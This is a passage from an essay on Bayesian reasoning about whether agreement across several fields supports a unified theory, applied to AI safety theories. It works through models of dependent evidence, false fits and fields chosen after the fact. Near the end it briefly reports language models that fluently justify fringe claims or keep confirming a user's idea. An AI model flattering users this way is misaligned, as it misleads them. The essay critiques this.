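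Myrvold separates them with another hypothesis, that somebody tossed two fair coins and the results happened to be the same. On this hypothesis, too, anyone who has read one record knows what is in the other, although the records have no common origin. The probability of getting both records is again 1 in 1,024, so the evidence raises the probability of the coincidence hypothesis by the same factor as that of the one-coin hypothesis.

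But two fair coins have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so the coincidence hypothesis starts out 1,024 times less probable than the plain hypothesis of two coins. The evidence makes these two hypotheses equally probable, and both end up far less probable than the single coin. The common origin is therefore more probable even without extra credit for explaining the match.

The philosopher Marc Lange thinks this misses what is special about explanation. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, describe his objection that Myrvold's account would give credit for unification even if someone just joined two unrelated theories together.

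Suppose a theory about bacteria and an unrelated theory about financial markets each have a 10% chance of being true. Researchers in each field then make a finding that had a 90% probability if their field's theory is true and 30% if it is false. The probability of each theory rises to 25%. The probability of the stapled theory, which is true only if both halves are, rises from 1% to 6.25%, which is 25% of 25%. It rises only because each half gained support from its own field, since the finding about bacteria doesn't change the probability of the market theory.

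Myrvold's bracket is about 0.03 bits here rather than zero, because if the stapled theory is false, at most one of its halves is true, which makes the two findings slightly less likely to occur together. Lange is right that stapling can add something, though the amount here is negligible. To add a large amount, the stapled theory would need a further claim that the two findings match, and that claim would usually be very improbable beforehand, like the coincidence between the coins.

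According to Castellani and colleagues, Myrvold and the philosopher Jonah Schupbach accept that Lange's cases receive support on this account. They reply that this looks wrong only to someone who already assumes that the support must come from explanation.

Lange also discussed Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. A rival hypothesis is that light isn't made of quanta but by coincidence always behaves as if it were. Both link the same phenomena, yet Lange holds that Einstein took the phenomena to support real quanta more. Myrvold answers that we should distinguish how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability from how probable the hypothesis ends up. The evidence raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, but the coincidence hypothesis ends up less probable because it was hardly credible to begin with.

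This seems right, and it also makes sense of a real dispute in astronomy. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky, and every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. If the planets orbit the sun, the backward motion occurs when the earth overtakes Mars, and the interval has to be 1/(1 − 1/1.88), or 2.14 years. In the earth-centred system of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, separate circles produce the two motions, and nothing in the basic scheme connects them. Ptolemy matched the observations by adding a rule that tied each planet's motion to the sun's. With the rule, the earth-centred system links the two figures just as well, but Myrvold argues that nobody had reason to expect such a rule before seeing the data. (Ptolemy still had a reason to prefer his system, because he thought that physics ruled out a moving earth.)

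The historian of science Michel Janssen defends common-origin inferences more directly. In 2002 he argued that scientists such as Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein traced striking coincidences to a common origin and treated the explanation as evidence. He ranked the main cases among "the strongest evidence ever produced by science". Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, find the history fascinating but too thin to justify the inference. Janssen relies on a few famous successes and doesn't establish how often the same reasoning fails.

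Inferring a common origin sometimes fails. Norton (2025), in *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*, points out that Newton said we should assign the same cause to the light of a cooking fire and the light of the sun. The fire shines because of a chemical reaction, and the sun because of nuclear fusion. Norton concludes that an inference to a common origin is only as good as the background facts that connect the cases. Castellani and colleagues add that conspiracy theorists also trace many separate events to a common origin, so doing this is not enough to earn a theory credit.

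Safety theories that appeal to selection can make the same mistake Newton did, because calling several processes "selection" doesn't show that they are similar enough to produce the same result.

Janssen seems to have become more cautious. Norton reports that Janssen now sees common origins less as a basis for inference and more as a reason to investigate further. Duerr and Wolf likewise say that common origins show which hypotheses are worth pursuing. Myrvold agrees that explanatory power can be a good reason to develop a theory, but treats whether the theory is true as a separate question.

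### Explanation and the starting odds

Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, argues that explanation plays a role in the prior probability. The paper adapts Lange's example of a patient with both an inflamed lining of the lungs and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus could cause both symptoms. Alternatively, the patient may have both flu, which in the example causes only the inflammation, and Bloom's syndrome, which causes only the rash.

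Suppose each disease makes its symptoms equally probable. Then the symptoms support lupus and the pair of diseases equally, and Myrvold's bracket doesn't distinguish between them. Once we assume the patient has lupus, learning about the rash doesn't make the inflammation any more probable. But if each disease affects one person in a thousand, and flu and Bloom's syndrome occur independently, only one person in a million has both. Lupus is therefore a thousand times more probable than the pair, both before and after we learn about the symptoms.

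Blanchard describes this advantage as "explanatory coherence". The two-disease hypothesis requires two unrelated explanations to be true. The lupus hypothesis uses the same explanation twice, so anyone who accepts it for the rash has already accepted it for the inflammation. Each explanation has an improbability of about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. The total is therefore about 20 bits for the two diseases and 10 for lupus.

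The advantage depends on how common the diseases are. Myrvold points out that if more patients had both of the other two diseases than had lupus, a doctor should consider the pair more likely. Blanchard accepts that a unifying explanation can be the less likely one for this reason. Blanchard also concedes that explanatory coherence does not favor a real common cause over a brute coincidence that accounts for the evidence equally well. The coincidence is the worse explanation only because it is so implausible to begin with.

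So Blanchard and Myrvold disagree less than it first appears. Both put any advantage of a common explanation into the ordinary calculation, either through the prior or through the probability of the findings. A defender who has already counted it there should not raise the total again because the theory "explains so much". (Castellani and colleagues argue that it can be further evidence if scientists had good reason to be surprised that any unified theory existed at all.)

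### A worked example with five fields

A hypothetical safety theory makes one definite prediction in each of five fields: biology, economics, physics, neuroscience and machine learning. Before checking any of the predictions, a reader gives the theory odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. All five predictions succeed. The reader judges that each finding had a 60% probability if the theory is true and 20% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3.

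If the findings are independent both when the theory is true and when it is false, the five ratios can be multiplied. One field alone makes little difference, bringing the odds to 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%. The probability rises to 8% after two fields, 21% after three, and 45% after four. After all five, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, which brings the odds to 243 to 100, a probability of about 71%.

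The reader hasn't measured any of these inputs. The prior odds are a guess, based perhaps on how often sweeping theories of this kind have turned out to be right. The 60% is also a guess, though it is easier to make when the theory is clearly stated. The 20% is probably the hardest to judge, because the theory could be false in many ways, and the reader has to estimate how likely the finding would be across all of them. The assumption that the fields are independent also needs checking.

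Small changes in these guesses have a large effect because the ratios from all five fields are multiplied together. If each finding had a 30% chance of occurring anyway, instead of 20%, the ratio in each field would be 2 instead of 3. The joint ratio would drop from 243 to 32, and the theory's final probability would be 24%. The table below gives the final probability for other guesses, still assuming that the five fields are independent.

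| Prior odds | Ratio of 1.5 in each field | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 43% | 76% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 7% | 24% | 71% | 97% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.8% | 3% | 20% | 76% |

Even when the results vary this much, writing down the numbers makes it possible to see where people disagree. People who say that five fields support a theory are already combining their impressions of the five. Someone who thinks the theory is probably true and someone who gives it 24% may differ only over whether such findings would turn up 20% or 30% of the time if the theory were false. Norton calls this kind of analysis a "smokescreen of superfluous mathematical formulae", and argues that purely subjective probabilities express only somebody's prejudices, and that if evidence lies behind them, we would do better to examine that evidence directly. It would certainly be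 a mistake to quote the 71% as a measurement.

The calculation must also include every field that somebody checked, even the unfavourable ones. Suppose the theory's defenders had looked at a sixth field, where the result was three times more probable if the theory is false. The joint ratio would be 81, and the probability would be 45%. If they reported only the five favourable fields, readers would calculate 71%.

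## Checking whether the fields are independent

The 71% in the worked example assumed that the five findings were independent. Suppose instead that biologists, economists, physicists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all rely on one source, such as a single mathematical model, so that if one finding favours the theory, all five do. All five findings then occur together 60% of the time if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. The joint likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 243, so the theory's prior odds of 1 to 100 become 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%.

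Myrvold's formula gives the same answer. Each field alone has a weight of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For two such fields, the term in brackets is log₂(0.6/0.36) − log₂(0.2/0.04), or −1.58 bits. This exactly cancels the weight of the second field.

Findings from several fields can count as independent here even though they may well go together because the theory is true, as fever and sore throat do when a patient has an infection. The worry is that the findings would also go together if the theory were false.

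### Four ways to share a source

Fields with different names and journals can easily share a source of error. Four questions catch most cases:

1. Did one field borrow its mathematics from the other? Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, was well known in economics before biologists used it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, R. C. Lewontin first applied it explicitly to evolution in 1961. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price popularised the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Economists then took up the evolutionary version. So if a biological model and an economic model both predict that competitors will settle into a certain pattern, they may be the same model. How long animals actually fight and what firms actually charge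 are still separate observations.

2. Do the same data lie behind both? Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, discusses the claim that long-lasting unemployment benefits help explain France's high unemployment. One piece of evidence is a correlation between benefits and unemployment across industrial countries. If an economist and a sociologist both calculate it from the same national statistics, they have one finding between them. Records of Austrian job seekers affected by a 1989 reform would add much more. Even separate data can have a common cause. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, point out that warm years in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe could both result from El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, rather than from climate change. (Neural networks that learned from much the same data raise a similar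 problem.)

3. Did the same person interpret both? Adler cited a thousand cases, but he had interpreted all of them himself. A safety researcher who decides that a bacterium, a firm and a neural network all "pursue goals" may likewise have applied one loose standard three times.

4. Did the theory come from one of the fields? Wentworth's revised theorems partly did, since he changed them to fit markets. In the running example, suppose the author built the theory around the biology, and would have built a different theory if the biology had been different. The ratio for biology is then 1, and the other four fields give 81, which brings the theory to 45%.

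Ely and Szentes's economic model of AI under natural selection can't independently confirm that natural selection is the right way to think about AI, because the model assumes this from the start.

### Whether varied evidence always counts for more

According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found that two reports from one source can support a hypothesis more than two reports from separate sources. This is a counterexample to the thesis, which some philosophers thought they could prove.

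In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable or useless, and nobody knows which. A useless source reports at random. In Claveau's simplified version of the model, suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true, each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a useless source gives a favourable report 20% of the time. Now suppose we receive two favourable reports.

If both results come from one source and the theory is true, the probability of seeing both is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232. If the theory is false, the source must be useless, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032. The likelihood ratio is 7.25, which raises the theory's probability to 88%.

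When the two reports come from independent sources, the probability that each is favourable is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 if the theory is true and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for two favourable reports is therefore (0.36/0.16)², or about 5.1, which raises the theory's probability to only 84%. In Bovens and Hartmann's fuller version, the sources report on an imperfect sign of the hypothesis. With the same settings for the sources, that version gives 80% when both reports come from one source and 77% when they come from two.

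One source does better here because a source that reports at random would probably have given conflicting reports. The first favourable report raises the chance that the source is reliable from 20% to 38%, and the second raises it to 76%. With two sources, the chance that each is reliable reaches only 46%. In the simplified model, a second report from the same source is better whenever (1 − t)(1 − a) is more than one half, where t is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that a useless source gives a favourable report.

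Claveau objected that scientific sources rarely fail in this way. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice will get the same answer twice, however misleading it is. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that particles called neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. Claveau argued that repeating the result with the same equipment would have persuaded hardly anyone, because other scientists suspected an error that would recur every time. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector. Such a fault is now the official explanation.

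Claveau therefore gave unreliable sources a fixed bias, so each gives the same report whatever the truth. In the example above, a second favourable report from the same source then adds nothing. The ratio stays at 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, and the theory's probability is 69%, compared with 84% for two independent sources. In this model, two fully independent sources always provide more support than one.

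The running example fits the model if each field has a 40% chance of being reliable and an unreliable field favours the theory one time in three. A favourable finding then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 60%, if the theory is true, and 0.6/3, or 20%, if it is false. If all five fields share a source with a fixed bias, the joint ratio is 3. If the shared source instead erred at random each time, the ratio would be 163, because five random reports would rarely all be favourable. Borrowed mathematics, reused data and a single interpreter all seem closer to a fixed bias. For example, a model's false assumption is false every time someone uses the model.

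#### Partial independence

Many sources, like OPERA and ICARUS, are only partly independent. When Claveau added degrees of independence to the model, the thesis failed again, because making two sources slightly more independent sometimes weakened their joint support for a hypothesis. But this happened only when each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that Claveau's measure of independence produces negative probabilities at some settings. In one case, the probability that one source is reliable while the other is biased in the hypothesis's favour is about −0.03%. Landes suggests a simpler measure that varies linearly from full dependence to full independence. The failures that Claveau found disappear under this measure, which seems a good reason not to worry about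 them. Landes doesn't claim to have vindicated the thesis, since Bovens and Hartmann's cases remain.

Some of the failures Claveau and Grenier found are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on the disputed measure. They concern whether a source reports twice on one consequence of a theory or once on each of two. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 50% and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A favourable report on one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. If the same source then reports that a different consequence also holds, the probability falls to 67%.

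The second success suggests that the source is biased, because both consequences would hold only about one time in nine even if the hypothesis were true. The probability that the source is biased in the hypothesis's favour rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. A reader might similarly grow suspicious of an author who finds that field after field supports a theory, if each field had only a one-in-three chance of doing so under that theory.

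Claveau and Grenier calculated how often this kind of reversal occurs across the possible settings of their model. Testing two consequences gave less support than testing one in 28% of the settings when the reports shared a source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how often each setting occurs in real research. They also found that greater independence between sources weakened support in 12% of settings, but that figure relies on Claveau's measure, so Landes's objection applies to it. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb with exceptions. In their model, however, two independent sources reporting on two separate consequences always provide more support than one source reporting twice on the same consequence.

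*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) models sources more realistically. Reliable sources sometimes make random mistakes, and biased sources lean towards favourable reports without always giving them. The variety of evidence thesis still fails, but in a considerably smaller area. A companion essay, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, gives the example of medical studies whose sponsors want a drug to look safe and effective.

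In this model, repeating one source is better only if a biased source distinguishes true hypotheses from false ones better than an unbiased one does. Suppose an unbiased study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 16. If a biased study always detects a real effect, repetition is better only if the biased study reports a nonexistent one less than 6.25% of the time (1 in 16). A study with a false-alarm rate between 5% and 6.25% is barely biased. Osimani and Landes therefore conclude that the thesis is true in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased.

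So the exceptions are little help in defending a safety theory with evidence from a single source. In these models, repeating one source works better than using fully independent ones only if unreliable sources err at random, or if biased sources are more informative than unbiased ones.

### Counting fields that are partly dependent

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence partly dependent fields provide. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

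Suppose n researchers estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance (average squared size), and r is the correlation between any two errors. If the variance of one estimate is v, the variance of the average of all n is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

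We can think of r as the share of each field's error variance that comes from something common to all the fields. If r is 0.5, five fields count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. The table applies this to the running example by raising 3 to the power of the effective number of fields and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 100 by the result. If r is 0.2, the odds become 21 to 100, and the probability is 21/121, or 17%.

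| Correlation between errors | Effective number of fields | Joint likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 51 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3% |

Adding more fields soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent fields can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand fields would provide less evidence than two independent ones, and confidence in the theory could not rise above about 8%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* similarly concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, because each additional one adds so little.

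The formula is only a rule of thumb here because it suits numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, but the findings in the running example are either favourable or unfavourable. For such findings, the correlation alone doesn't determine the answer.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that all five fields depend on one source and a 90% chance that they are fully independent. The correlation between any two findings, with the theory's truth or falsity held fixed, is again 0.1. If the theory is true, the probability of five favourable findings is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.13. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.02. The ratio is 6.4, so the theory's probability reaches 6%, compared with 34% in the table.

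The ratio falls so far because five independent fields would hardly ever all produce misleading findings, while a single shared source could easily make all five misleading. If the theory is false and all five findings still favour it, a shared source is by far the most likely explanation. Even a 1% chance of complete dependence would lower the ratio from 243 to 36. The theory's final odds would then be 36 to 100, a probability of 26% instead of 71%. Anyone who quotes a very large joint ratio therefore needs to be extremely confident that the fields don't share a source.

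### Looking for more independent evidence

A reader can start by tracing each field's claim back through its citations to an observation or an assumption, and then counting the separate starting points. If the claims from biology, economics and machine learning all lead back to one game-theoretic model, while those from physics and neuroscience each have a separate origin, the five fields provide only three separate sources.

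Checking citations can miss a lot, since researchers also pick up ideas from textbooks, teachers and colleagues without citing them. It helps to name the assumption that the fields might share and ask whether each would still have reached its conclusion if that assumption were false. If so, the fields are dependent in the way that matters, even if their papers never cite one another.

Findings by people who didn't know the theory are also valuable, because they had no reason to tilt the results for or against it. For example, biologists measured E. coli's wasteful loop before Wentworth made his prediction. A theorist can still choose which of these findings to mention, so someone could ask a specialist who hasn't heard of the theory to collect all the measurements of a certain kind. For a vague property such as modularity, the specialist could rate diagrams of real and randomly wired systems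 without knowing which are which.

It also helps to find fields whose likely errors point in different directions. In Claveau's model, the direction can matter a lot. Suppose a field has a 40% chance of being reliable. If an unreliable finding would favour the theory nine times in ten, a favourable finding has a likelihood ratio of (0.4 + 0.54)/0.54, or 1.7. If an unreliable finding would favour it only one time in ten, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.06)/0.06, or 7.7. So if the theory is that people choose consistently, a favourable result from psychologists who specialise in irrational choices should count for more than one from economists who assume consistency in their models.

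A shared error can't explain agreement if it pushes the results in opposite directions. Early critics of OPERA suspected that the clocks at the two ends of the neutrinos' path were out of step. That error would make travel times look too short in one direction and too long in the other, so it could not have been the whole explanation if neutrinos sent both ways had seemed to travel faster than light. A loose definition of "goal" is much harder to expose this way, because it makes every field seem to support the theory.

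## Estimating how easily a false theory would have fitted

Even independent fields give a theory little support if it could have fitted them whatever they showed. In the running example, each finding had a 60% probability if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. Suppose instead that the theory's main terms are so loose that its author could have matched it to almost any result. Each fit might then have a probability of 95% if the theory is true and 90% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Five such fits give a joint ratio of 1.31, which raises the theory's probability from 1% to about 1.3%, compared with 71% in the running example. The theory would need fits from 85 independent fields to rise above 50%.

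A failure would be more informative than a fit. Its probability is 5% if the theory is true and 10% if it is false, so one failure halves the odds that the theory is true and cancels nearly thirteen fits. But defenders of a loose theory rarely report a failure, because they can usually explain it away, as Adler did.

Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that it is a mistake to trust a theory with free parameters just because it fits the data closely. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not fit, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was likely beforehand. For example, if a theory forbids values above 10, a measurement of 8, give or take 5, hardly tests it. A more precise measurement doesn't test it much either if everyone already expected a value below 10. They knew of no theory in psychology that was supported mainly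 by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

### When a unified theory is surprising

The 90% is hard to judge because the author usually knew the findings before building the theory. The reader needs to estimate the probability of a false fit, which is the probability that somebody could have built a theory fitting all the fields even if no such unified theory is true. Estimating how well this exact theory would have done if it were false isn't enough, because different findings would have led the author to a different theory.

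This number is central to the 2025 model by Castellani and colleagues. Suppose scientists have data from several fields. If the truth about those fields is unified, at least one unified theory fits the data, namely the true one. If the truth is not unified, some unified theory may still fit the data collected so far, though it will fail on data that nobody has collected yet. Let u be the probability that the truth is unified, as judged before anyone finds such a theory, and let f be the probability of a false fit. Once someone has found a unified theory that fits,

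probability that the truth is unified = u / (u + (1 − u) × f).

A unified theory can fit because the truth is unified, which has probability u, or by luck, which has probability (1 − u) × f. The formula divides the first probability by the total. If f is 1, the answer is just u, so finding the theory adds nothing. If f is one in ten, finding it multiplies the odds by ten. In general, the likelihood ratio is 1/f. (The formula assumes that finding a unified theory tells scientists no more than that one exists.)

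Particle physicists can estimate f by calculation. The standard model describes the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces with three mathematical symmetries, which sort the known particles into sets. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the same particles exactly fill sets belonging to a single larger symmetry. Grand unified theories hold that this larger symmetry is real. About 3.2% of the collections of particles that physicists might plausibly have found would fill such sets, so f is 0.032. If u is 0.03, the fit raises the probability that the larger symmetry is real from 0.03 to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.032), or 0.49.

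Castellani and colleagues chose the starting value of 0.03 as an illustration, and someone who started at 0.01 would end at 0.24. The calculation covers only this one piece of evidence, so 0.49 is not an overall assessment of grand unification. A safety theory poses a further difficulty because nobody can list all the findings that biologists and economists might have made and count how many would have fitted a theory of that kind.

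Castellani and colleagues also imagine a history in which Einstein proposed special relativity without any new experiment to support it. Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism seemed to rest on incompatible principles, so physicists had good reason to doubt that a single theory could cover both. Finding one that did would have been strong evidence for it, even before anyone tested its new predictions. In their view, Myrvold's account leaves out this support, because no fact about mechanics would have helped anyone predict a fact about electromagnetism.

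Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the separate fields and then adding a bonus for surprise would count the same agreement twice, because both calculations use the theory's fit with the fields' findings. The formula is more useful when the author built the theory after the findings were known, and the separate ratios are more useful when the author stated definite predictions beforehand.

### From a unified truth to a particular theory

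Castellani and colleagues divide the reasoning into two inferences. Scientists first infer that the truth is probably unified, because otherwise it would be odd for any unified theory to fit the data. They then infer that their unified theory is probably the right one, because they know of few or no others that fit.

In a toy example, ten theories fit the available data, and only one of them is unified. Scientists consider the unified theory twice as probable as each of the others, so it starts at 2/11, or 0.18. If they were already certain that some unified theory would fit, finding it leaves the probability at 0.18. If they thought a false unified theory had a one in ten chance of fitting, the formula raises the probability that the truth is unified to 0.69. There is also about a 10% chance that a second unified theory fits equally well, in which case the scientists may have found the wrong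 one. Allowing for this reduces the probability that their theory is right to 0.66.

The second inference can fail even when the first succeeds. If four unified theories fitted equally well, the 0.69 would be split between them, and each would have a probability of only 0.17. Something like this happened with grand unification. The symmetry that Georgi and Glashow first used led physicists to other large symmetries that fitted the known particles just as well. This made each symmetry less probable, but it did not weaken the idea that the forces are unified. Newton's theory, by contrast, did not provide a method for building rivals to it.

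A lack of rivals is evidence for a theory only if people have looked hard for them. Few people look for rivals to most safety theories, and a theory's own author has little reason to. Which rival is true can also matter more for safety than whether any unified theory is true. A single principle might well govern organisms, firms and neural networks, but the principle that selection removes waste would give much less reason for alarm than the principle that selection produces systems that seek power.

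### Surprise that comes from ignorance

Whewell was surprised that Newton's law covered regularities nobody had connected before. Castellani and colleagues agree that this surprise mattered, but hold that surprise supports a theory only if it rests on a sound judgement of what theories people could have built. Someone who doesn't know the possibilities may be surprised by a fit that a better-informed person would have expected.

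They think this is the main mistake of people who believe conspiracy theories, who are impressed that one plot explains so many separate events. A plot can explain almost any event, and if evidence of it is missing, the believer can say that the plotters hid it. The probability of a false fit is therefore close to 1, so the fact that one plot explains many events is almost no evidence for it. Castellani and colleagues argue that Janssen and Blanchard, who both give weight to common explanations, would have to credit a well-crafted conspiracy theory in the same way as a unified scientific theory. Blanchard, at least, can reply that a secret plot by hundreds of people may be less probable to begin with than a series of unrelated accidents.

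Respectable scholars can face the same problem. Linguists have long wanted to explain how the Indo-European languages, which include Hindi, Russian and English, spread so widely. Two popular accounts each attributed the spread to one major cultural change. One was farming, which expanded from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, from around the sixth millennium BC. The other was horse riding, which let people from the Eurasian steppe travel long distances quickly from around 3000 BC.

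Linguists had two rival accounts that both seemed to fit what they knew, which was already a sign that a false account could easily fit. Castellani and colleagues argue that neither account gained much support from fitting the evidence, because the evidence was so thin that a diligent scholar could be expected to find some single-cause account that fitted it. They report that genetic studies of humans and horses have since made both accounts more doubtful and may point to a more complicated history.

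### Choosing the fields afterwards

Even a theory with fixed definitions can appear to have wide support if its author chooses the fields after seeing which ones fit. Suppose a false theory has a 20% chance of fitting any one field. The chance that it fits all five fields on a list written in advance is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. But if the author looks at thirty fields, the theory will fit six of them on average, and the chance of finding at least five to write about is about 0.74.

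The table assumes, as in the running example, that a true theory fits any one field 60% of the time and that the fields are independent. The reader learns only that the theory fitted at least five of the fields the author tried.

| Fields tried | Chance that a false theory fits at least five | Likelihood ratio | Final probability, from prior odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00032 | 243 | 71% |
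| 10 | 0.033 | 25 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| 30 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.3% |

It is much better to know all thirty results. Each fit multiplies the odds by 3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half. If exactly five fields fitted and twenty-five did not, the odds would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. The theory would need at least twelve fits out of thirty before the full record favoured it. (A field that the theory has no consequences for counts neither way, but the author has to say so before seeing what researchers there found.)

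Authors can also choose which topics to draw on within a field. Biology includes bacteria, ant colonies and immune systems, and a theorist needs only one good example to report that biology supports the theory. If a false theory has a 20% chance of fitting any one topic, and the author can look through ten topics in each field, the chance of finding at least one that fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A false theory can therefore reach roughly the 90% in the running example even if all its definitions are precise.

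### Testing how flexible a theory is

One way to measure a theory's flexibility is to try fitting the opposite theory to the same fields. For example, defenders of the claim that selection makes systems modular can point to organs in animals, departments in firms and specialised parts of neural networks. The opposite claim is that selection makes systems tangled, with each part doing several jobs. Its defenders can point out that many genes affect several traits, employees in small firms often do several jobs, and single units in neural networks often respond to several unrelated things.

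If both lists seem about equally convincing, such examples have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The claim about modularity may still be true, but its support has to come from measurements, such as comparisons with randomly wired systems.

A second test compares real findings with invented ones. For each real finding, someone who knows the field writes a plausible result that researchers could have got instead. A defender of the theory, who doesn't know which results are real, judges which ones fit it. The invented results stand in for what researchers might have found if the theory were false. Suppose the defender accepts nine of ten real findings and eight of ten invented ones. The likelihood ratio is 9/8, and five such fields would give a joint ratio of only 1.8. If the defender accepts nine real findings but only three invented ones, the ratio is 3, as in the original running example. Ten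 findings are too few for a precise estimate, but they can show that a theory fits nearly everything.

This test works only if the defender doesn't recognise the real findings, so it is best to choose obscure ones. A language model could easily write the invented findings. It could also play the defender, but it can probably write a fluent defence of any result. Someone should therefore set the definitions and the rules for what counts as a fit beforehand, so that the outcome depends more on the theory's flexibility than on the model's fluency.

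Other people can choose the fields, so that the author doesn't select the ones that fit the theory. They might draw fields at random from a list of university departments, or ask specialists who haven't been told about the theory to pick important findings. The author then writes down what the theory implies in each field before looking at the findings. This is a harsh test for a theory with a narrow scope, but an author who claims that a principle holds wherever there is selection should be able to identify where selection occurs.

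When an author has already chosen the fields, a reader can ask how many the author tried. Old drafts, talks and forum posts often mention examples that the author later dropped. If there is no record, the reader can guess a number and see how much it changes the final probability. In the table above, going from five fields to ten lowers that probability from 71% to 20%.

### Theories written with language models

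Fitting a theory to known findings used to take a lot of work, but language models have made it easy. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, searched company accounts for patterns that predict which shares will do well. They started with 31,460 candidates and kept the 96 that passed strict statistical tests. A language model then wrote three complete papers about each pattern, each with a different economic explanation. The papers sometimes cited studies that do not exist.

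Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* describes a later version in which a newer model wrote four papers on each of 95 patterns, producing 380 papers in about 12 hours. If only one of the four explanations for a pattern is right, the other three are false theories that fit. The model produced the requested explanations for every pattern, so the probability that a false theory of this kind would fit seems to be close to 1.

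Novy-Marx and Velikov call this industrialised "HARKing", short for hypothesising after the results are known. They admit that good scientists have always done it, citing the legend of Newton and the apple. As a remedy, they propose judging an explanation partly by the new, testable predictions it makes beyond the finding it was written to explain.

Human explanations in the same field have a poor record too. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared 200 published patterns with patterns found by mechanically searching 29,000 accounting ratios. Returns from the mechanically found patterns fell to 51% of their earlier level after the period the original researchers had studied. The published patterns did only modestly better, and those explained as a reward for taking risk did no better than the mechanical ones, perhaps slightly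 worse. So the patterns were partly real, but a respectable theory about why they existed was little help in predicting which would last.

Physics has similar examples. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, and no accepted theory explains its value. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave a chatbot ten fringe papers about the constant and told it to treat them as authoritative. The chatbot then fluently explained how to derive the constant from the packing of spheres, the structure of crystals, and formulas involving π, the golden ratio and other well-known numbers. Two experts gave its answers about packing and crystals zero out of ten, but gave the same model seven and eight out of ten on those questions when it had no fringe papers to draw on.

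Collins and colleagues instructed the model to behave this way, so their demonstration doesn't show how often it happens by accident. But the fringe papers illustrate a false fit, because many different formulas come very close to the same number and at most a few of them could be the real explanation.

People can also arrive at an empty theory without intending to. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists signs that this has happened. The theory often combines several fields, introduces new terminology, and uses words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". The person who developed it may also have had a long conversation with a model that kept confirming the idea. Many cross-field safety theories share some of these features, which is a good reason to run the tests above, though it doesn't make the theories false.

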